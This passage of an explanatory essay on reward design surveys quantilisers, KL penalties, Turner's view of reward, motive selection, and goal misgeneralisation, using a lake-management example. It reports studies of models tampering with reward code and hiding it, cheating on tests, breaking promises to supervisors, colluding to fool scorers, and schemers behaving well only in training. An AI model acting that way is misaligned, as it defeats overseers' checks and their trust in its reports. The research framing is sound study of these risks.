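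They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. With noise-free labels, √(log M) accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak performance, compared with about half for a linear function of M. The pattern persisted when noise changed a third of the labels. Plain log M fitted almost as well in most tests, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact square-root form. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards and concerns average gains, so staying within the limit does not rule out a rare disaster.

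Nor does a good fit to the data provide one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to high *regret*, the shortfall between what the chosen policy achieves and the best available. Suppose the lake's plans have normally distributed true values, and the reward model scores nearly all of them perfectly. One plan in 10,000 is a disaster worth −5 that it scores at 10. Its average error is just 0.0015, but the result depends heavily on how many plans the system compares:

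| Plans compared | Expected true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | −1.7 |
| 100,000 | −5.0 |

A test on a few hundred ordinary plans would probably miss the fault. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that developers measuring error should give exponentially more weight to high-scoring responses, because training with a KL penalty makes those responses exponentially more common.

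A more accurate reward model isn't always more useful for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can lead to much slower progress than one that gets most pairs wrong. If the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the system currently produces, the system has little to learn from. A model that misorders most pairs can still produce faster progress if it scores one good response well above the others.

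*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) found the same rise and fall in a best-of-n experiment. When a learned model chose the answer, the true score peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. When a program checked the answers by running them, it kept rising, to 0.83. The paper concludes that reality is the one reward nobody can game, but this goes too far because someone still has to choose which part of reality to check. Wang and colleagues point out that a test of the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess with an invented justification.

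Another option is to retrain the reward model as the policy's behaviour changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new labels by giving more weight to the old examples that most resemble what the policy now produces. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but reweighting cannot add information about plans that are absent from the old examples.

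### Stopping before the maximum

Some methods keep a flawed reward but have the system aim for less than the highest score. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law suggests this can work, since it guarantees that some small amount of optimisation does good.

The simplest method is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a geometric reason, using the same picture as Skalse and colleagues, in which each policy is a point and each reward is a direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly similar directions, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both. Eventually the policy reaches the boundary of what is possible and has to follow it, which may lower the true reward. The paper derives a stopping rule that provably avoids this drop. To use the rule, the designer needs an upper bound on the angle between the two directions, and a cautious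 bound stops training while the true reward could still safely rise. Maier and colleagues would object that nobody has such a bound for a general-purpose system.

A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a *base distribution* of ordinary behaviour, such as the plans the lake's staff would draft. It ranks these plans by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, for example the top 1 per cent.

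No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If harm is never negative, expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its ordinary level, however badly the proxy scores the harmful plans. If one staff plan in a million would poison the town, the chance rises to at most one in 10,000 when q is 1 per cent. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the trade-off looks like this:

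| Fraction q | Average proxy score, in standard deviations | Largest possible increase in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.8 | 10 times |
| 1 per cent | 2.7 | 100 times |
| 0.01 per cent | 4.0 | 10,000 times |

Moving from the second-last row of the table to the last raises the average score by about half and multiplies the possible harm by a hundred. A quantiliser is also of little use for problems that ordinary behaviour almost never solves. If one staff plan in a billion would restore the lake, a quantiliser with a q of 1 per cent has little chance of picking it.

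The guarantee also applies to each choice separately. If the system quantilises every daily decision with q at 10 per cent, some ten-day sequences could become 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but then the officials need a base distribution over those plans.

*Satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term, means accepting any option that is good enough. Kwa and colleagues model one version as picking at random from ordinary actions that score above a threshold. This is a quantiliser whose q is the fraction of actions that pass, so the same limit on harm applies. If the error has a heavy enough tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the average for ordinary actions.

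A satisficer that doesn't choose at random has no such protection. If the officials ask for a 95 per cent chance of clean water, a plan to plant reed beds may pass, but so may a plan to take over the region's power supply. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that satisficing may not be stable either, because building a maximiser, or becoming one, is often a way to meet the threshold, and the satisficer's goal doesn't penalise this. The officials also give up any improvement above the threshold, and they have to guess where to set it. If they set it too low, doing nothing may pass, and if they set it too high, perhaps only plans with scoring errors will.

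### Reading the reward as a target distribution

A KL penalty changes what a reward asks for. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is the one from Goldilocks' Law, with λ equal to 1/β. It gives each outcome y the probability

π(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

The system's ideal behaviour is a spread of outcomes rather than the single highest-scoring one. The reward determines how much more or less likely each outcome should be than it is under the base model. In 2022, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley compared this to Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

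Suppose the staff would choose between three plans with the probabilities below, and the proxy badly overrates poisoning the algae:

| Plan | Base probability | Proxy reward | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant reed beds | 50% | 1 | 72.5% | 0.06% |
| Aerate the water | 49.99% | 0 | 26.7% | 0.001% |
| Poison the algae | 0.01% | 5 | 0.8% | 99.9% |

When β is 1, the staff's strong reluctance to use poison mostly outweighs the error. Poisoning becomes more likely than planting reeds when β drops below about 0.47. As β approaches zero, the system becomes an ordinary maximiser.

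On this reading, the size of the reward matters. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, whereas it wouldn't change which plan an ordinary maximiser prefers. An author who knew exactly how likely each future should be could set each future's reward to β times the logarithm of the ratio of its target probability to its base probability, provided the base gives some chance to every future the author wants. Choosing target probabilities differs from scoring how good each future is. The officials may know that clear water is better than murky water without having a view on how often a system should produce each.

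The penalty discourages good unusual plans as much as bad ones. A brilliant plan that the staff would propose once in a billion times needs about 21β more reward than an ordinary one before the system is likely to choose it.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) identifies a second drawback. Training shifts a model towards one fixed weighting of people's aims, which helps if that weighting is right and stays right. If the next council cares more about farm income and less about fish, the trained model may be less useful to it than the original. Gans therefore often prefers to train for accurate predictions and apply preferences afterwards, although building preferences in can be better for users who would struggle to apply them.

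### Staying close to an imitation

Quantilisers and KL penalties rely on a base whose behaviour is safe. The staff's behaviour might be safe, but developers don't have it in a form that a computer can sample, so they use a model trained to predict what people would do. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that staying close to such a model can still allow very bad behaviour.

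An ideal imitator would consider every explanation of the staff's past behaviour and give simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that the staff follow their usual routine until the lake first freezes over, and from then on do whatever raises the buoys' readings. This is absurd, but if the lake has never frozen, nothing in the records contradicts it, so the imitator has to give it some weight.

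Suppose that weight is one in a million. A system that acts exactly as this explanation predicts then has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most the natural logarithm of a million, or about 14 nats, over the whole deployment, even if it keeps manipulating the buoys for decades after the freeze. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments already reached about 10 nats. A limit strict enough to prevent this manipulation would also leave little room for useful improvement over the imitator. The quantiliser's guarantee still holds, but its bound is now a multiple of the imitator's level of harm, which may be much higher than the staff's.

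The argument is mainly theoretical. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice, but they considered 2024 systems too weak to show it fully. Real language models generalise differently from their ideal imitator, and may give absurd explanations much less weight than it does.

Their alternative is an imitator that asks for help when plausible explanations of the staff's behaviour conflict. It would take an action on its own only to the extent that all of those explanations support it. At the first freeze, it would call the staff instead of guessing. Someone would have to be available to answer. The system would also need help most often in unfamiliar situations, where the officials might most want it to find something they hadn't thought of.

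## Whether training on a reward produces a system that pursues it

A quantiliser ranks plans by their proxy scores because someone programmed it to. Most trained systems contain no such step. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called its *weights*, until the network tends to act in ways that scored well. The designers then have to work out what, if anything, the network is trying to achieve. Even if the lake authority had an idealised reward that scored every history of the valley correctly, a system trained on it might pursue something else.

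### What a reward does to a network

In the *policy gradient*, a simple form of reinforcement learning for neural networks, the network gives each possible action a probability and the system picks one at random according to those probabilities. The training program then changes the weights by

Δθ = α × Gₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ (theta) is the weights, α sets the size of each step, and Gₜ is the return from time t onward. The last factor is the direction of change in the weights that makes the chosen action more likely in that situation. The return only determines how far the weights move along that direction, and whether they move forwards or backwards.

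Suppose a tiny version of the lake system has a single weight, which sets the probability of running the pumps. It starts at 50 per cent, α is 0.1, and the system happens to run them:

| Return | New probability of running the pumps |
|---|---|
| 10 | 62 per cent |
| 1 | 51 per cent |
| 0 | 50 per cent |
| −10 | 38 per cent |

Many training programs first subtract a baseline, such as the average return in similar situations, from the return. With a baseline of 12, a return of 10 lowers the probability of the action to about 48 per cent, so the same reward can make an action more or less likely depending on the baseline.

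Averaged over many trials, these changes push the weights towards higher expected return, so it is fair to describe the training program as climbing towards reward. But the network does not have to receive the reward as an input or contain anything that represents it. If someone disconnects the reward function after training, such a network behaves exactly as before.

### Turner's three claims

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) concludes from this that reward is not by definition a trained agent's goal, that reward functions do not represent goals, and that training will not produce systems that mainly seek the reward signal. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting the reward with the task undone to doing the task without reward.

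The claim about definitions is the easiest to defend. Textbooks often say that the agent's job is to maximise reward, and theorems guarantee that some learning methods eventually find the best policy. Turner points out that the conditions of those theorems don't hold in the real world. If they held for people, everyone would eventually seek out an extremely rewarding drug, even one on the far side of the world. Real learners never try most of the actions available to them, and one that tried everything would soon destroy itself. So whether a trained system seeks reward depends on what it has learned.

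Turner also makes the stronger claim that reward functions don't represent goals. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the number changes how the system thinks. The cancelling bonuses that Andrew Ng and colleagues studied illustrate the difference between specifying a goal and changing how a system thinks, because they leave the best policy unchanged but can greatly change what a system learns during training. But Bowling and colleagues showed that a reward function can express an author's preferences exactly. It can therefore represent a goal to the person who wrote it even if it only adjusts the network's weights, and much of the disagreement is about what "represent" means.

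Turner illustrates the claim about what training produces with the example of eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it. These might be "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends", neither of which is about reward. If you had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have been strengthened too, and enough such meals might lead you to care about reward for its own sake.

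Similarly, suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments are about rubbish, so training strengthens them. Later the robot discovers what the button does and considers pressing it. If it wants the rubbish put away, it can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to stop putting rubbish away. Like Schmidhuber's planner, it evaluates the change by its present goal and leaves the button alone. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands this, because a robot that pressed it by accident early on could pick up the habit.

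Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this favours pursuing anything that accompanies reward as much as it favours wanting reward itself. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as wanting reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about it. He expected trained agents to value reward somewhat, as people value pleasure, but not as their main motive.

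### Planners, and models that have read about reward

Some algorithms do search for reward, such as best-of-n sampling and the game-playing program AlphaZero, which looks through possible future moves for those with the best estimated chance of winning. Turner accepts that AIXI, the idealised agent in Ring and Orseau's thought experiments, would seize its reward, but he doubts that practical training produces anything like it. In his 2023 note, he limits his argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly.

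That limit is less clear than it looks, because a training method that does no planning can produce a network that plans. Suppose the lake system chooses one of two pumps each morning and gets a reward of 1 whenever its chosen pump works. One pump works on 80 per cent of days and the other on 20 per cent, and an engineer occasionally swaps them. If the north pump is the more reliable one at first, a network without memory learns to choose it. After a swap, the network keeps choosing the north pump until further training slowly shifts its choice to the other one.

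A network that receives its past rewards as inputs can learn a better policy. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that a swap has just happened, four failures in a row make a swap more likely than not. A well-trained network would then switch pumps without any change to its weights. The policy gradient has produced a system that uses rewards to work out what to do next, which shows that the training method alone doesn't determine what the trained network pursues. Using rewards this way doesn't make the network a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, since reward and a working pump always go together here.

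In 2022 Turner argued that thoughts about reward would arise too late to become a system's main motive, because he assumed the system would acquire other motives before it had a concept of reward. But a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner withdrew his argument in December 2025.

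He kept all three claims, though he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. A model that has read many stories about AIs chasing reward may come to act like one, and it has proved easier than he expected to give language models whatever priorities a developer wants, which would presumably include reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimiser by itself. To refute him, a published result would have to show a system that

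- chooses reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks,
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it, and and
- learned to do so from standard training, not from instructions or examples that told it to seek reward.

A stricter version also requires evidence that reinforcement learning alone was responsible, such as the behaviour appearing in a model that was not trained on text about AI. These tests are clear but demanding. A lake system that cleared the water by poisoning everything in it would not count, because that is specification gaming and does not tamper with the reward signal. Turner's prediction could therefore come true without reassuring the officials much.

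### Which motives training favours

Turner's argument about selection assumes that doing the task better always earns more reward during training. But a flawed reward is sometimes higher when the task is done worse. Suppose that in a few training runs the buoys drift into the clean inlet. A system that wants a clean lake hauls them back, which lowers its score, while one that wants reward leaves them there, and training strengthens whatever led it to do so.

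Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, turn this into a general method. They treat a system's behaviour as the result of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. To predict how well a motive will do, they draw a causal graph from the system's actions, through test results and reward, to the motive's influence in deployment. A motive is *fit* to the extent that acting on it increases that influence.

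In a simple graph, three kinds of motive are as fit as possible. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something else close to the point where training selects one pattern over another. A *schemer* wants something that comes later, such as a long-term goal it can pursue only if people deploy it, so it behaves well in training. A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn full reward, perhaps one for passing tests and another for pleasing a reward model. The kludge is closest to what Turner had in mind.

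The motive the developers intended is less fit than all of these whenever disobeying the developers earns more reward. Even a small disadvantage can matter over a long training run. Suppose the intended motive starts out 100 times as influential as reward-seeking, and each round of training shifts the ratio by 1 per cent towards reward-seeking. The two are level after 463 rounds, and after 1,000 reward-seeking is about 200 times as influential. If chances to earn more reward by disobeying are so rare that each round shifts the ratio by only 0.01 per cent, the two are level after about 46,000 rounds.

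Real training doesn't follow such a simple rule, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect it always to select the fittest motive. They compare fitness to evidence in Bayesian inference, because the outcome also depends on how likely each motive was beforehand. Many current models seem to finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, so training couldn't reinforce them. Training a model to imitate people and giving it a description of the intended behaviour may also make the intended motive much more likely from the start.

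Other considerations conflict. A single general goal is a simple way to do well everywhere, including on new kinds of task, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over a patchwork. But a patchwork needs less reasoning at each step, and it may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. Far more long-term goals could lead to scheming than there are forms of fitness-seeking, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to keep working out why reward helps its real goal, and training might gradually remove that reasoning because the reasoning never changes what the schemer does. Nobody knows how to weigh these points, so the model is more useful for comparing hypotheses than for forecasting. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives.

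Developers can also make the intended motive more likely to survive training without fixing the reward. If a coding test is easy to cheat, they can tell the system during training that cheating on this test is allowed. A system that follows instructions can then cheat without disobeying, and so earn full reward too. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, leaves the flawed score unchanged but removes the conflict between scoring well and following instructions.

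### Several ways to want reward

Systems that care about reward could still want different things. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes several possibilities. One system might want a high reward for the task it is working on. Another might want a high return on its current action alone. A third might want to be the system that people deploy, even if that means getting less reward now.

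These wants lead to different behaviour in an *honest test*. Suppose the authority puts the lake system in a sealed computer, gives it control of its own reward, and tells it truthfully that it can have the maximum for leaving the simulated lake dirty:

| What the system wants | Takes the offer? | Likely behaviour once nobody scores it |
|---|---|---|
| A clean lake | No | Keeps cleaning |
| Reward on this task | Yes, if it believes the offer | Unclear |
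| To stay in use | No | Whatever keeps it in use |
| Some long-term goal | Probably not | May seek power |

The test can expose a system that pursues reward on this task, although such a system may refuse if it suspects that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. The test cannot distinguish a system whose goal is a clean lake from one whose goal is to stay in use, because both refuse.

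Redwood Research is most worried about developers continuing to train a failing system until it passes. They may get a system that no longer believes such offers or has learned to protect its place in deployment. A company racing its competitors has a strong reason to take that risk.

A reward-seeker's behaviour after training is hard to predict, since there may be no reward left to seek. It might act as though training were still going on, or its other motives might take over. Whether it could benefit from taking over the valley depends on how far ahead it plans. It probably couldn't do so in time if it thinks its task ends tonight, but it might if it treats a year of running the lake as one long task. A reward-seeker can also be a useful monitor, because it would report another copy's misconduct as long as reporting brought it reward.

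### Rewards for not getting caught

Steven Byrnes argues that almost all reward functions in use have a more basic fault, which is that they depend only on a system's visible actions and the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls such reward functions *behaviourist*. They can't distinguish a penalty for stealing from a penalty for getting caught stealing, and he expects a capable system to learn to avoid getting caught.

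Suppose the lake system gains 3 points whenever it secretly dumps polluted water downstream, and loses 10 if an inspector notices. By day, inspectors notice half the time, so dumping averages −2 points. At night, they notice one time in ten, so it averages +2. Training therefore discourages dumping by day and encourages it at night. As the system grows more capable, it finds more situations where, as at night, it is unlikely to be caught, and Byrnes thinks the habit will generalise to much more serious secret plans.

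Byrnes's argument is mainly about a hypothetical AI that learns as he thinks the human brain does, but he extends it to future language models that owe most of their abilities to reinforcement learning. He thinks people avoid the problem partly because the brain's rewards depend on thoughts as well as actions. Someone can feel pride by imagining how a friend would see them, even if no one is watching. His alternative is a reward function that similarly depends on what happens inside the system.

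An idealised reward that received the whole history would also penalise the dumping at night, so Byrnes's argument doesn't apply to it in this form. But history alone doesn't reveal motives. If one system cleans the lake because it wants clean water and another because it wants reward, and both act identically, even an idealised reward for what they do has to score them the same, so training doesn't favour either.

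### Cheating and its motives

Evidence from language models is plentiful but hard to interpret. Turner points out that almost all the cheating people have observed is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. A model's written reasoning is also inconclusive, because a model that writes "This will get a higher reward" might want reward for its own sake, want it as a means to some other end, be copying a phrase from text about AI, or loosely mean "this will do well".

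In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a model, now very old, would tamper with its own reward. Carson Denison and colleagues trained it on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering users to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a new task where it could edit the code that computed its reward. It edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered tests in a way that hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the code in 100,000 trials. Learning to game tasks can therefore lead a model to tamper with its reward without being trained to do so. But a system that cared mainly about reward and understood its situation would have tampered far more often than about once in 700 trials.

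Cheating in general is much more common in some recent models than in others. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This spread makes it hard to argue that current training methods inevitably produce frequent cheating.

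The test is weak evidence about motives, because it counts tampering with the scorer together with other shortcuts. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, which might reflect carelessness or a strong drive to finish. A low rate of shortcuts is also ambiguous, since a system might refrain from cheating because it cares about the task or because it expects someone to notice.

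Instructions can help rule out misunderstanding as a cause of cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated 33.0 per cent of the time, for example by looking up published solutions. When the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. Some of the original cheating may therefore have come from models that didn't know or didn't care that it was against the rules until they were told explicitly. The remaining cheating is harder to attribute to misunderstanding, and the warnings made four models cheat more often.

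Britain's AI Security Institute also found that models cheated on cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Ignorance of the rules therefore can't explain these cases, but either a strong wish to solve the challenge or a wish for reward could.

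Models also cheat because they have seen others do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as having failed review. An agent interested only in reward would have little reason to copy a method it had just seen fail, so imitation probably plays a large part. Still, nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, which is consistent with agents having some concern for whether their work is accepted.

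A system that attacks its scorer is not necessarily pursuing its own reward. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that worked together to fool or tamper with a benchmark's scorer. Some of them risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To separate reward-seeking from these other motives, researchers have to create a situation where the motives lead to different actions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believe. They define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does, as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its *grader* rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's work.

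Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of programming and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. Both copies then write programs. A model that serves users should follow the users' preference in both cases, and a reward-seeker should follow the grader's.

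Each part of the design rules out another explanation. The documents describe only what the grader and users prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The styles, such as single or double quotation marks, are neutral, so neither choice is more competent or more honest. The grader's and users' preferences conflict because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too. The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in a prompt because capable models often recognise that as a test. One model responded that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

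Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or a company's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four kinds of test. They then applied the method to four stages in the training of a version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had undergone reinforcement learning for ability but no safety training. On average, the model favoured the grader more as training went on. When the grader was not involved and the model had to choose between users, leadership and an invented law, its choices changed much less.

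A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. A general urge to finish tasks can't explain the late result, because the model usually left the task undone when it thought the grader rewarded honesty. Nor can a commitment to honesty, because the model broke its promise far more often when it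 thought the grader rewarded finishing the task.

The method also gave sensible results on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. That training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so at least the first had probably acquired a broader tendency to please graders.

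This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from one training run of one family of models, which lacked the safety training that a released model receives. Most of the tasks were short. The invented documents might have changed more than the intended beliefs, and models often failed to recall them during harder tasks. The result counts against the view that a model's knowledge of its grader has little effect on what it does, but it doesn't refute Turner's prediction, because choosing quotation marks or keeping a promise is not an attempt to influence the reward signal.

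Researchers can also check by looking inside a model. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers found internal signs that Claude Fable 5 was reasoning about graders when its written reasoning didn't show it. When the researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. *From personas to intentions* argues that studying a model's motives requires evidence both from its internals and from experiments that bring its possible motives into conflict.

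Neither result shows whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. At the lake, both kinds of system would keep their promises to the residents as long as they predicted that a grader would reward honesty. Once the grading stopped, the system that pursued approval for its own sake might still keep them out of habit, while the one that had been protecting another goal could pursue that goal.

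## How a wrong target differs from an unforeseen goal and from incoherence

After a year of running the lake, the system has drained the lower basin, where the fish used to spawn. None of the officials wanted or expected this. They can't tell why it happened from the empty basin alone, because at least three different faults could have produced it.

The reward may have been wrong. Perhaps it measured the share of the lake's water that met the standard, and the 40 per cent that failed was all in the lower basin. Draining the basin raised the share from 60 to 100 per cent. In this case the system had a *wrong target*. It competently brought about a bad state because its reward ranked that state highest.

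The reward may instead have been right, but the system learned a different goal from it. In every simulated valley used for training, the lower basin may have held the worst pollution, so emptying and refilling it was the first step towards a healthy lake. A system trained this way could learn the goal of emptying lower basins. In the real valley, the lower basin was the healthiest part of the lake, so even an idealised reward would give the result of emptying it a very low score. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the reward only during training.

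Another possibility is *incoherence*, where draining the basin served no goal at all. In this case, the system started the pumps to take a sample, then lost track of the pumps during several thousand other steps. If the officials could rerun the year from the same starting point, the system might flood a farm instead, or clean the lake without mishap.

People might call the result of a wrong target, an unforeseen goal or incoherence unintended or chaotic. The reward score helps to separate the first two. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the score is high for a wrong target and low for a misgeneralised goal.

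### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on it with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The layout changed from level to level, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

They then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "move right" had earned the same rewards in training, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. The reward function was correct, since it gave these agents nothing when they missed the coin.

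An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and found that their agent did only somewhat better. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. It suggests that the small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from any interest in the coin. A developer who saw only the 59 per cent figure could easily have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin with moderate skill.

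When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for the coin much more reliably, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. So the lake authority might have needed only a few simulated valleys with a clean lower basin, but somebody would have had to realise that the state of the lower basin was the detail to vary.

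It is also hard to know in advance how much variation is enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the trained mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position during training within a small region near the corner helped only a little, and the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

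Sometimes the training doesn't settle what the goal was. In a second version of the maze, the agent got its reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is a misgeneralised goal if the designers wanted lines but the intended behaviour if they wanted yellow things, and nothing in the agent's experience distinguished the two.

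A useful means can also become a goal. In a game with keys and chests, an agent got a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

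According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce skills that work in new situations, and another goal that correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. Most real tasks meet both conditions. Whether a system then learns the wrong goal depends on which goals its network learns easily, and the researchers expect it to favour goals that involve simpler features or that it can satisfy more often.

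"Goal" here describes behaviour, and a system that behaves as if it has one goal may be inconsistent inside. The CoinRun agents had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest when the agent was next to the end wall. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it ran through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues don't claim that either part was planning, so these experiments don't show how a system that does plan would generalise.

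### Yudkowsky and Soares on what training produces

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gaps like this one would be fatal in a superintelligence.

They begin by claiming that many different drives would produce the same good behaviour in training. An AI trained to paint your barn red might care about red barns, but it might also like moving its arm in smooth patterns, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from you. Any of these drives would get the barn painted, and the AI most likely ends up with a mixture of them.

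Training tends to produce whichever drive is easiest to produce. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares this to the way squirrels came to hoard nuts. A squirrel that understood winter and wanted descendants could plan its stores, but that takes a sophisticated brain, and an instinct to bury nuts was much easier for natural selection to find. The paper suggests that something similar explains why language models flatter people. Users' approval doesn't distinguish between a model that helped them and one that told them what they liked to hear.

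The next step is that the drives stop leading to the same results when conditions change. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to nutritious food, but now it leads people to sweets. The last step is that greater capability widens the gap, because a capable agent changes its own conditions. A taste for sugar couldn't lead people far from good nutrition until they learned to refine sugar. Similarly, a lake system with a drive to move water through pumps is harmless while it has eight pumps. If it could build pumping stations, it might find much better ways to satisfy that drive than looking after a lake. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence would probably pursue something that seems pointless to us, and that human extinction would be a side effect.

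Their main evidence for the last two steps is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception, and men do not form long queues to donate at sperm banks. Yudkowsky also asked his online followers whether they would pay a dollar for a million children to each be born with one of their chromosomes, which in evolutionary terms equals having about 21,700 children. Only 51 per cent of more than 1,500 people said yes, and 30 per cent did in a version that cost $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the polls too seriously.

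### Breeding instead of evolution

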